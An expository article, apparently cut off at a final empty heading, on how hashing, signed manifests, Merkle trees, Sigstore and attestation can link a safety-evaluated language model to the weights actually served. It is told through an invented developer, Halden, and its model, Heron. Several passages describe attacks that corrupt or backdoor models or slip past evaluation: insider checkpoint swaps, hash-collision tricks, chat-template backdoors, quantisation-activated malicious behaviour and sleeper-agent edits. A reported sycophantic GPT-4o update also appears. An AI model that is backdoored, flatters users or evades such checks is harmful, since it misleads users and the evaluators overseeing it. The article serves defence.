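# Cryptographic signing and attestation that tie an evaluated AI model to the weights that ship

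## From the model that was tested to the model that is served

A trained large language model is a set of files. Most of the bulk is weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The rest includes configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on. The whole set, exactly as the developer stores or releases it, is the model's artifact. Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations on one artifact and publish the results. The public then uses a model with the same name, on computers it never sees. Cryptographic signing and attestation are techniques, most of which come from ordinary software security, for checking that this model has the same weights as the one that was tested.

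The question arises mainly because the model's files are moved. An invented example gives an idea of how many parties handle them.

### Heron's route to its users

Halden, an imaginary company, has just trained Heron, an imaginary model with 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The training software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, every hundred steps. Halden now has to choose which checkpoint to ship, and the choice matters. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports scores from two training runs that produced models for GitHub's coding assistant. Checkpoints scored 14 or higher out of 19 on a quick test, and the team shipped the best scorers, step 690 from one run and step 590 from the other.

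Halden chooses the checkpoint from step 48,200. Training engineers, storage administrators and any automated job with the right credentials can write to the storage that holds it. Any of them could, even by accident, leave the checkpoint's label on the wrong weights. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models' internal representations form during training, reports such a mix-up in public copies of Pythia-2.8B, a research model with a published series of checkpoints. An automatic comparison of file contents found checkpoints with different labels but identical weights. Checking file sizes or confirming that the files loaded would not have caught the problem.

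Next the checkpoint goes to the testers. Halden's own safety team gets the files, while the outside evaluator gets a private API, an interface for sending requests to the model over a network, and so depends on Halden's staff to serve step 48,200 through it. Testing takes weeks and developers are in a hurry, so an evaluator may well get an earlier checkpoint. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators tested refusals and deceptive behaviour on an early snapshot, whereas xAI's own results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless the card notes otherwise. It is good that xAI disclosed this, but the card gives no date or step number for the snapshot, so a reader can't judge how much training lay between the two.

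Serving Heron at 16 bits is expensive, so Halden's inference engineers convert it to 8 bits per weight, a step called quantisation, which shrinks it to about 70 gigabytes. Rounding changes the stored numbers throughout, so even a correct conversion produces files that don't match the tested ones and need their own fingerprint. An engineer could deliberately substitute other weights at this step by running the conversion script on a different checkpoint, because everyone expects the output to differ from the input. A wrong setting in the script could also cause damage that is harder to notice. Halden might rerun its safety tests on the 8-bit copy or decide that the difference is too small to bother.

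Deployment software then cuts the 70 gigabytes into eight pieces, one for each chip in a server, and copies them to several hundred servers, some of which Halden rents from a hosting company. Halden's platform engineers and the hosting company's administrators now also have access. A server that missed part of an update might hold seven new pieces and one old one. Somebody who altered only a few servers would affect a small share of requests, and an outside tester's requests might never reach those servers.

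When a server starts, it reads the model's pieces into memory, translates the model's operations for the server's chips and may add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Whatever the files on disk contain, anyone who controls the server can interfere at this point, and bugs can also affect the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from three Claude models for several days in late summer 2025, and a compiler bug affected a fourth for almost two weeks. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs it on three makes of hardware, each of which needs its own optimisations.

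The last stage is the public API, where a router sends a user's request for "Heron" to a server. Other software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and filters inputs and outputs. The served configuration is everything that shapes the answer, including the weights, sampling settings and routing. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that providers change parts of this configuration on their own schedules, often without changing the public name; even the backend fingerprint that OpenAI attaches to responses proved too unstable to identify a configuration.

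Recent incidents show how much can go wrong at this stage. The third of the 2025 bugs that InfoQ describes was a routing error, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to be brief, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API and the inference layer were unaffected. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and even a perfect proof that the right weights were running would not have revealed them.

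A model's name may also fail to identify one set of weights. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions of the same models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the versions only by month. Conversely, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two names for one underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. If Fable's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Both companies announced these arrangements openly.

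### Checkpoint substitution

Checkpoint substitution is the replacement of the evaluated weights with different ones before or during deployment. Most of the incidents above fall outside this definition because they involved changes to the system around the weights. Substitution deserves separate attention because it leaves the safety evidence describing a model that is not the one deployed. If someone swaps Heron's weights after the tests, the refusal rates on Halden's website and the evaluator's report in the regulator's files remain accurate for step 48,200, but people are using a different model.

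In Ristea and Mavroudis's more formal account, a claim that a system has some property asserts both that somebody evaluated a particular configuration and found the property, and that people who use the system under its public name reach that same configuration. They call the claim "bound" if the name leads to the same configuration throughout the period, region and group of users for which someone wants to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may still be correct about some system, but nobody can determine which one. A claim can become unbound without any malice. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and the company rolled it back within four days. The label stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. A dishonest provider could also tune a changed system to match the old one on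 the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the case for treating deliberate model swaps as a distinct threat. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard poisoned training data as the main way to corrupt a model. They worry less about direct tampering with weights because crude edits leave traces. Zeroed weights are easy to spot, and random noise sharply increases the model's prediction error, which developers log at each checkpoint. They make an exception for model swaps, in which attackers can take their time training a poisoned model elsewhere before putting it in place of the real one. In a shorter essay, Banerjee argues that swaps are a concern because an attacker with access to the deployment machinery "sidesteps every data-level defense entirely".

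Banerjee and Aarne's preferred remedy is to sign checkpoints and verify where the weights came from at each stage of development. Banerjee would also have developers regularly check the weights against a reference hash while the model is in service. Both concede that such checks are much harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no stable reference.

They judge signed checkpoints the most promising defence against swaps, though they spend only a couple of sentences on the point and don't compare the alternatives. The judgement still looks right, for a reason they don't state. A swap is one of the few attacks on a model in which a known good copy exists, so comparing the served weights with that copy shows whether they were replaced. If the training data was poisoned, the official weights are themselves poisoned, and comparing copies can't detect the attack.

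They may also have understated the value of the remedy. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a "sleeper agent" in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. Such a small, targeted edit does not necessarily disturb the error curve as random noise does, but it changes the file, so any comparison of file contents would catch it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which looks at the security of AI-written software, similarly recommends signing and recording both weights and training data so that platforms can verify which checkpoint they run. It remains hard to judge how likely a swap is, and Banerjee gives no example of one that has happened.

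### The tools

A hash function turns input of any size into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing one bit anywhere in Heron's 140 gigabytes gives a very different one, and hash functions like SHA-256 are designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same digest as the first. Halden and its evaluator can therefore check whether they hold identical files by comparing 64 characters over the telephone.

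A digest doesn't show who computed it. Halden needs a digital signature for that, which uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. Halden keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing software combines the private key with Heron's digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits that digest and came from the matching private key. The check fails if somebody alters the file or signs with another key. Signing authority is the power to produce a signature that others accept as approval.

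A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to. If anyone deletes or alters an entry, others can detect the change. If Halden logs every signature it makes on a Heron release, users can reject any copy whose signature isn't in the log. A thief who steals Halden's private key could still sign a fake Heron, but would have to record the signature publicly for those users to accept it.

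Those tools deal with files, and they lose their grip when a server loads the files into memory. Two hardware features carry the check further. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a machine whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change by ordinary means. Hardware attestation is a report on what software and settings a machine started with, which a chip in the machine signs with a key of its own. The report contains a measurement, that is, a digest of the firmware, code and settings, and whoever receives it compares the measurement with a reference value, the digest they expected. (Software-security texts also use "attestation" for any signed, machine-readable claim about a file, such as how somebody built it. "Signed statement" is a less confusing name for that.)

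### Same bytes, approved bytes, safe model

People who discuss signed models often run three questions together. Are these the same bytes? Who approved them? Is the model safe?

A matching digest is very strong evidence that the served files contain the same bytes as the tested ones. A signature is evidence of approval, but it proves only that someone used the key, not what that person intended. Neither shows whether the model is safe. If poisoned training data put a backdoor in Heron, the weights from step 48,200 contain it, but their digest will still match on every server and Halden's signature will still verify. Conversely, Heron's 8-bit copy may be perfectly safe even though it doesn't match the tested files.

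Ristea and Mavroudis make the same point about conventional software, where a security finding lists the affected versions and a firmware audit gives a hash. These identifiers let a later reader work out whether the finding applies to the system they have, though they don't make anything secure. A safety evaluation is of little use to anyone who wasn't involved in it unless they can do the same.

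### Who can check what

| Party | Can check for itself | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The digest of every copy it stores | Its own staff, and the machines it rents |
| Insider at the developer | Whatever the job gives access to | The colleagues and systems outside that access |
| Outside evaluator | How the tested model behaves; its digest, if the evaluator has the files | That the same weights go on sale |
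| Regulator | Documents and published signatures; files, if it has the power to demand them | That the documents describe the running system |
| Hosting company | That the files it received match the developer's signature | That the developer signed the weights it tested |
| User of a hosted model | The answers that come back | Everything behind the API |

The insider is hard to classify because the same person is best placed both to notice a swap and to carry one out. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders at executive level can often override security controls as well.

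Regulators can have the legal power to act against an AI developer without knowing which version of its model was at fault. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States opened proceedings or demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.

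Users who download an open-weight model can hash the files themselves, but users of a hosted model have very little evidence of which model they are using. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers that covers whether readers of a study could use an identical version of the system it describes. They generally can't if the model is available only through an API or a chat window, unless the provider guarantees that the complete system will stay fixed. The problem is worse when access goes through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", whose operators resell access to well-known models through their own credentials without documenting where the requests go. A researcher who measures a model's safety through one of these may be measuring a different model.

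The user can then only run statistical tests on the returned text. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit of this kind that needs 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. The main obstacle is that honest providers use different decoding and serving settings, which change the text. A test that flagged every departure from one reference copy would wrongly flag many honest providers.

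## Reducing a model to a hash

Halden and its evaluator can check that their copies of Heron match by comparing digests, but only if both hash the model in the same way. SHA-256 takes a single string of bytes, but Heron is a folder whose 140 gigabytes of weights might fill thirty files, alongside a tokenizer, several configuration files and a readme. Developers reduce the folder to one digest using a manifest, which lists each file and its digest.

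### Building the manifest

Halden could simply join all the files end to end and hash the result. But joining loses the boundaries between files, so moving the last thousand bytes of one file to the start of the next would leave the digest unchanged. It would also be slow, because SHA-256 works through its input in order and can't share one long string among many processor cores. A manifest avoids both problems, and Halden's software can build one in four steps:

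1. Fix the list of files, writing each path relative to the model's folder so that the folder's location doesn't matter.
2. Hash each file separately, or cut very large files into shards and hash those.
3. Write down each path with its digest, in a fixed order and format.
4. Hash the list itself.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this design for all but small models, for which a single hash may be enough. The last step produces a root hash, which can identify the whole model in test reports and other documents.

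Sigstore, an open-source project, makes a tool for signing models. By default, the tool computes one SHA-256 digest per file, and it can also hash shards of 1 GB in parallel, according to its documentation, *model_signing.hashing*. Hashing is the slowest part of signing because the software has to read every byte of the model. The manifest is tiny. With 1 GB shards, Heron's would have a little over 150 entries.

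The root hash depends on the hashing procedure as well as the model's bytes. Putting the same entries in a different order changes it, and so does hashing by shard instead of by file. Anyone who publishes a model's digest therefore has to publish the procedure too, or make sure that everyone uses the same tool with the same settings.

To check a copy, the evaluator hashes the files again and compares the result with the whole manifest. A note in Sigstore's code, *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, warns that looking up each file's digest separately can miss a renamed file, a deleted file or two files with swapped names. In all three cases, every remaining file's digest is still in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the full check on a small IBM model, where verification fails after someone deletes one configuration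 file.

Signing each file separately has a similar weakness because, as Red Hat points out, users can mix and match signed files. Last year's Heron tokenizer and this year's Heron weights could both have valid signatures even if nobody had ever tested them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that avoids this by signing the whole list.

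### Two kinds of attack on a hash

Hash functions need two properties that are easy to confuse. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly make a second file that matches a given file's digest. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a digest.

Collisions are much easier to find than a match for a fixed digest because the attacker chooses both files. Matching one fixed SHA-256 digest takes about 2^256 attempts, since each random variant of a file has a 1 in 2^256 chance of success. An attacker looking for a collision can compare every new file with all the earlier ones. N files contain about N²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely once N reaches roughly 2^128. Trying that many files would take a billion computers about ten trillion years at a billion files per second each. Cryptographers call this 128-bit collision resistance,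 and Sharif (2026) judges it sufficient against current threats in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*.

The hash property that protects Heron depends on the attacker. An administrator at the hosting company who wants to swap the weights after Halden has published the digest needs a second preimage, meaning different files that produce that same digest. An engineer who prepares the files at Halden has more freedom and could try to construct a harmless Heron and a harmful one with the same digest before anyone else has seen either. The engineer could then give the harmless one to the evaluator and ship the other, and the shipped model would match the evaluator's own record of the digest. Preventing this second attack requires a collision-resistant hash function.

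The distinction matters for older hash functions such as MD5, which dates from the early 1990s. An ordinary laptop can find MD5 collisions within seconds, but nobody has a practical way to find second preimages. A manifest of MD5 digests would therefore still stop the administrator but do little to stop the engineer. Weights files also suit a collision attack well, because changing the last bit of a few weights hardly affects the model, so an attacker can generate as many harmless variants as they need.

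A dishonest engineer would find it easier to swap the weights before anyone hashes them than to defeat SHA-256, and the manifest would then record the wrong model. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible. It notes that a claim made at the end of training differs from the same claim made at publication, since an insider could have tampered with the model in between. For Heron, the training software should hash the step 48,200 checkpoint when saving it, and the evaluator should compute the digest independently on receiving the files.

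### Merkle trees

If a manifest has only one digest per file, a server has to read all of a 5 GB file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the server check a small piece alone. To build the tree, software splits the data into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the digests in groups, repeating until a single root hash is left.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models in enclaves, uses an example with 140 GB of weights, the same size as Heron. Its system relies on dm-verity, a Linux component that can check data as a server reads it. A textbook hash tree, which hashes digests in pairs, would have 26 levels for this much data. dm-verity instead packs as many digests into each block as will fit, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page. A block has 4,096 bytes and a SHA-256 digest has 32, so each block holds 128 digests. The numbers for Heron are as follows.

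| Level | Blocks of 4 KB | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Digests of the data blocks | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level of digests | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 17 | 70 KB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KB |

The root hash is the digest of the top block. The four levels of digests take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size. This share barely changes with model size, because each level is about 1/128 the size of the one below it, so all the levels together add at most about 1/127. Tinfoil measured the same 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB.

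Suppose a server wants to check block number 20,000,000. It reads the block, hashes it and compares the result with the entry for that block in the first level of digests. That entry might have been changed too, so the server hashes the whole block of 128 digests that contains it and compares the result with an entry one level up. It does the same at the next two levels, then compares the hash of the top block with the root hash. It has read five blocks, about 20 KB, instead of 140 GB. An attacker who changed the data block would have to change a digest at every level above it, which would produce a different root.

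The procedure depends on getting the root hash from a trustworthy source. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "there is no other authenticity beyond this point". The root also depends on how the model's files are packed and hashed. Tinfoil's software packs them into a disk image before building the tree, and dm-verity adds a value called a salt to each hash. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the documentation of that software, explains that the salt comes from the model's name and revision, so identical files under two names have different roots. Neither root will match the digest of an ordinary manifest. If Halden's evaluator records a manifest digest and the servers report a Merkle root, someone has to rebuild the tree from the evaluated files to connect the two.

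### What manifests leave out

A manifest protects only the files it lists. Suppose Halden's script hashes only the thirty weights files, and someone then edits the chat template. The template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, including markers for who is speaking. Every digest would still match, but Heron might behave quite differently.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how much an attacker could do by changing a model's chat template but not its weights. They added fewer than ten lines to the template, which inserted hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. Across eighteen models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. They measured no decline without it, so an ordinary evaluation would have found nothing.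 They also uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and its automatic security scans raised no warning.

Those experiments used GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer settings and template into one file. A digest of the complete file covers the template, unlike a digest of the weights alone. That digest is still of limited use if it comes from whoever repackaged the model, because it will match that person's template. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing the template with the original publisher's version. They concede that many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons, so the comparison would raise many false alarms. A developer like Halden has an easier task because it knows which template it tested and can put it in the manifest.

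The tokenizer and configuration files also belong in the manifest. Altering the tokenizer changes the numbers the model receives for the same sentence. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes a setting in many Hugging Face configuration files that specifies where to fetch files from. Attackers can edit this setting to direct users to a malicious model. Listing the configuration file in the manifest exposes such an edit, but not a later change to the contents of an outside address that the original file already points to. A careful developer would therefore copy everything the model needs into the folder before hashing it.

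Some models come with their own program code, usually because their design is too unusual for standard software. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including that of the well-known DeepSeek-R1. If the user allows the code to run, it has the same access to the machine as any other local program, and it could load different weights or rewrite the model's answers. Siddiq and colleagues also traced which files the loading process could reach, and found that about half of the 128,487 Python files across five sharing sites could run while a model loads. Guessing from a file's name whether it matters is risky, so Halden would do better to hash all of them.

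Adapters are easy to overlook because they often sit in a separate folder. Heron's base weights can match while a server adds an adapter that removes the model's refusals. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes one digest over the base model and its adapter, so swapping the adapter changes the digest. If Halden offers several adapters, it needs a separate digest for each combination it approves.

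Other gaps come from the signing tool's options. Sigstore skips the files that Git, a version-control program, uses for bookkeeping, and lets the signer name other files to skip. This is usually harmless. IBM's published command for verifying its Granite models skips only two Git items, and the standard example in Sigstore's documentation skips a readme. But a signer could also skip the chat template. Since version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool records the skipped files in the signature and automatically skips them again at verification, so a user who sees "verification succeeded" should still check which files the signer left out.

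The same version added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. With this option on, an attacker could add an adapter or code file next to the signed files and verification would still pass. Whether the added file has any effect depends on which files the loading software reads.

Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, raise a related problem. The manifest can record the target's contents at the time of hashing, but if the target is in a folder that other people can write to, they could replace it after the check and before the server loads it. By default, Sigstore's tool stops with an error when it finds a link, though users can set it to follow links. Halden could avoid the problem by replacing each link with a copy of the file it points to.

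### When the served copy has a different hash

Even a complete manifest of the tested Heron won't match the files on Halden's servers. The rounding to 8 bits changes the numbers, and resharding (cutting the weights into pieces for the chips) changes every file even if the numbers stay the same. Converting to another file format rewrites the headers and may reorder the contents. Merging an adapter adds its numbers into the base weights, so neither original remains as a separate file.

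Sharif's proposal solves part of this problem by hashing each tensor (one named block of weights, such as a layer's matrix) and combining the digests in a Merkle tree. Moving whole tensors between files would then leave the root unchanged. For Heron's eight pieces, a checker would first have to rejoin the tensors that the deployment software split. The tree would also need to include each tensor's name, shape and number format, because the same bytes can mean something else if any of these changes. Hashing tensors doesn't cover the template or the tokenizer, and it can't help with quantisation.

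Statistical tests can sometimes recognise a changed copy. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) develops a score for whether one model descends from another. It found the pattern behind the score in six families of language models and tested the score on models after common kinds of further training and processing. The score is useful for tracing where an unlabelled model came from. But a copy of Heron retrained to be dangerous would also descend from Heron, so ancestry is of little use in judging whether the safety results still apply.

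Halden could avoid the problem by testing the final served form. It would convert the weights first, hash the 8-bit files and run the safety evaluation on those. The digest in the evaluation report would then match the files on the servers, and nobody would have to trust the conversion. The drawback is more testing, because a company that serves a model on several kinds of hardware may have several final forms, and every change in the conversion would require new tests, often just before a launch.

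There is a strong safety argument for repeating the tests on each served form. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that seemed harmless at full precision but turned malicious when quantised to GGUF. On three popular models, the attack made a difference of up to 88.7% in tests of insecure code and 85.0% in tests of inserting content that the attacker wanted. The attack can work even if the person converting the model is honest and uses the standard software. Evaluating Heron at 16 bits and proving that the 8-bit copy came from it would therefore not rule out this kind of attack. If Halden can't repeat every test, it should at least run a smaller set on each served form, including the tests whose failure would do the most harm.

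Another possibility is to make the conversion reproducible, so that repeating it produces exactly the same bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes a manifest for quantised models that records the software and settings used. Anyone with the original weights can then rerun the conversion and compare digests. Existing formats for build records can already hold this information, and the paper would make it mandatory.

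Tinfoil gets identical bytes each time it packages a model by fixing the model's exact revision, running the software in a container identified by its own digest, and pinning the versions of the tools inside. It also sets the hashing options explicitly in case the defaults change. Users can run the packaging directly on their own machine, without the container, but the output then depends on which versions they have installed. Quantisation is harder to reproduce than packaging. Some methods adjust the rounding to a set of sample texts, which the record would have to include, and graphics chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change a weight to a neighbouring value.

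Reproducibility also helps only people who have the original weights. An outside evaluator with Heron's files could repeat Halden's conversion, but the public and evaluators with only API access could not.

If nobody can repeat the conversion, Halden can at least publish a signed record linking one digest to the next. In Sharif's individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, the record would include the conversion method and the digests of the full-precision weights, the quantised file and the conversion tool. A reader could follow these records from the served file back to the evaluated checkpoint. CoSAI similarly wants a new signature whenever somebody quantises, fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model, and calls the resulting sequence signature chaining.

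A signed link is easy to produce and works for secret weights, but it is only as reliable as its signer. An engineer who ran the conversion script on the wrong checkpoint could sign a record that names the right one, and both digests in it would be genuine. Sharif proposes adding to the record the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so that unusually large errors could reveal tampering. This might well expose a crude swap if someone with access to both sets of weights recalculates the errors. It would probably miss the attack by Egashira and colleagues, because ordinary rounding produces the harmful behaviour in that attack.

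Halden should therefore treat a signed link as a claim for someone else to check. A second engineer, or an evaluator with access to the files, could rerun the conversion on a separate machine before the 8-bit copy ships. Resharding and most format changes are easy to check, because the checker can reassemble the tensors and confirm that every number is the same. If a conversion doesn't reproduce exactly, Halden could run it inside an enclave and have the hardware attest which files went in and which came out.

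## Signing the manifest with OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

A manifest, like any digest, doesn't show who made it, so someone who replaced Heron's weights could publish a matching manifest. Halden therefore needs to sign the manifest, and users need to check that the signature is Halden's.

The main open format for signing the manifest is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool in April 2025, and the written specification followed in June. The tool is part of Sigstore, which also runs a free public service for signing software. OMS can use that service but works without it.

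### The signature file

An OMS signature is a small file that sits beside the model. CoSAI explains that storing the signature inside the model would mean adapting every model format, and developers keep inventing new ones. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for Red Hat's version of the tool, describes the file's layers. From the inside out, they are:

1. The file list gives the path and digest of every file that the signature covers.
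2. A statement in the in-toto format, a common standard for claims about software, wraps the list. It adds a label called the predicate type, which marks the claim as a model signature under version 1.0 of the scheme. It also has room for other fields, which the developers hope to use for model cards.
3. An envelope in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) holds the exact bytes of the statement and the signature over them.
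4. A Sigstore bundle, stored as JSON text, holds the envelope and whatever a user needs to check it, such as a certificate or a proof from the transparency log.

The predicate type distinguishes a model signature from other claims that use the same outer layers. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that records of how a model was built and inventories of its components can also be in-toto statements in Sigstore bundles. Software that expects a model signature should reject a bundle containing one of those, even if Halden signed it.

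CoSAI considered several other formats for the file list, including the software inventory standard SPDX and the manifests that container software uses. It concluded that they do more than a model signature needs.

### Checking the signature

CoSAI wants users to establish who signed a model before they look at its contents. For Heron, a full check would go like this:

1. Before downloading anything, the user decides whose signature to accept and with which algorithm.
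2. The user's software checks that the key or certificate in the bundle belongs to that signer.
3. It checks that the signature fits the statement.
4. If Halden signed through Sigstore, it also checks the log's proof and confirms that the signature dates from the period when the certificate was valid.
5. It hashes the model's files and compares them with the whole signed list, looking for missing and extra files as well as changed ones.

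People can easily get the first step wrong because anyone with a Google account can sign a model through Sigstore. An attacker could sign a fake Heron under their own name, and the signature would be valid. The tool therefore makes the user supply the expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, give a specific IBM email address. Users should get the expected identity from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls that page could change both the model and the identity listed there.

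The user's settings must also determine the algorithm. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a well-known failure in JSON Web Tokens, a format for login credentials. A token's header could specify the algorithm "none", and some libraries accepted the token without checking a signature. Sigstore now offers fixed combinations of signature algorithm and hash function, and takes the choice from configuration or policy instead of from the signed data.

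The checking software can have bugs too. According to Sigstore's release notes, version 1.0 of the OMS command-line tool could report success and return a success exit code after a failed verification. A release gate (an automatic check that blocks unapproved models) that relied on that code might have let altered models through. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Halden could catch this kind of failure by occasionally testing its gate with a deliberately damaged copy of Heron.

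CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory, because someone could change the files in between. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how this can happen on Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers. A preparatory program downloads the model to a shared folder, and the main program loads it from there. Even if the preparatory program checks the signature, another program with access to the folder could alter the files afterwards. If only the main program restarts, it loads the files again without a new check.

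### Keys and certificates

OMS lets the signer choose how to hold the private key. The choice affects how users recognise the signer and what an attacker would have to steal.

| Option | How users recognise Halden | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | A public key that Halden publishes | A copy of the private key |
| Company certificate | A certificate from Halden's own certificate authority | A copy of the private key, or control of the authority |
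| Hardware module | A public key or certificate, as above | Permission to use the module |
| Sigstore | A login or workflow identity | Control of that account or workflow |

A bare key pair is the simplest option, since two commands create one. But, as Sigstore's documentation points out, users then need a tamper-proof way to get the public key. If somebody steals the private key, Halden has to tell every user to stop trusting the matching public key, and convince them that the message with the replacement is genuine.

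A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to a name. Many large companies already run an authority that issues certificates to staff and servers, so a user who trusts the authority can accept new signing keys without fetching each one separately. NVIDIA signs its models with a certificate, which users following its *Model Signature Verification* instructions download from the same catalogue service that supplies the models and their signatures. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three, but users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate, or compared its fingerprint with one from another source, would notice the change.

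A hardware security module is a separate device that keeps the private key inside it and signs on request. An intruder on Halden's signing server can't copy the key, but can request signatures from the module until someone cuts off access. OMS has supported these modules since version 1.1.0. It can read the module's PIN from a file, which is useful for automated signing, but anyone who can read that file and reach the module can sign as Halden.

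Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. In its account of the version 1.0 launch, Google recommends Sigstore as the default for models because the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace stolen ones.

### How Sigstore signs a model

Suppose an automated job at Halden signs the final Heron files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* outlines the process, which has six steps:

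1. The job gets an identity token from a provider that Sigstore accepts. The token is a short-lived, signed confirmation of who is asking. A person could log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft instead. For a job on GitHub, the identity is the address of the workflow file that defines the job, with its branch.
2. The signing software creates a new key pair for this one signature.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the identity to the key. The certificate expires within minutes.
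4. The software signs the statement that contains Heron's file list, then discards the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which adds an entry and returns a proof of inclusion.
6. It saves the certificate, signature, proof and a signed timestamp in the bundle.

Users can still check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the timestamp shows that the signature was made during the few minutes when the certificate was valid. A thief who recovered the discarded key would need a new certificate to make a valid signature with it.

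The proof of inclusion shows that Heron's entry really is in the log, without making users download the log. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. If the log had only four entries, A, B, C and D, with Heron's as C, Rekor would hash each entry, hash the digests of A and B together, do the same for C and D, and then hash the two results together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, it would provide two digests, the one for D and the one for A and B combined. The user's software does the rest:

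- It hashes C and combines the result with D's digest, which gives the digest for C and D.
- It combines the digest for A and B with that one, which gives the root.
- It compares this root with the one in the checkpoint, Rekor's signed summary of the log. (This is a different thing from a checkpoint of a model.)

If somebody had altered entry C, the roots would differ. The proof grows by one digest each time the log doubles in size, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 digests, or just under 1 KB.

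The log exposes misuse of Halden's signing identity only if somebody at the company watches for entries that it didn't make. It doesn't guarantee that every user gets the same model. Someone with Halden's identity could sign two different versions of Heron, log both, and give them to different users. Both copies would pass every check, though people could discover the second signature in the log. Google's claim that the log rules out "split-view" attacks, so that any user would get exactly the same model, is therefore too strong. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, unless independent witnesses compare and countersign its checkpoints.

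A public log can also reveal more than a developer wants. If Halden logged every checkpoint of an unreleased model, outsiders could see when it signed each one and under which identity. OMS also works with private Sigstore installations, but the public can't check a private log. Halden could reasonably use a private log during training and the public one for releases.

Signing with a workflow identity also makes the workflow a target. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes computer vision software. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and carried valid signed statements. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no signed statements. This difference helped investigators work out how each release had been published,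 but users who checked only for a valid statement would have accepted the first batch.

### Who signs, and who checks

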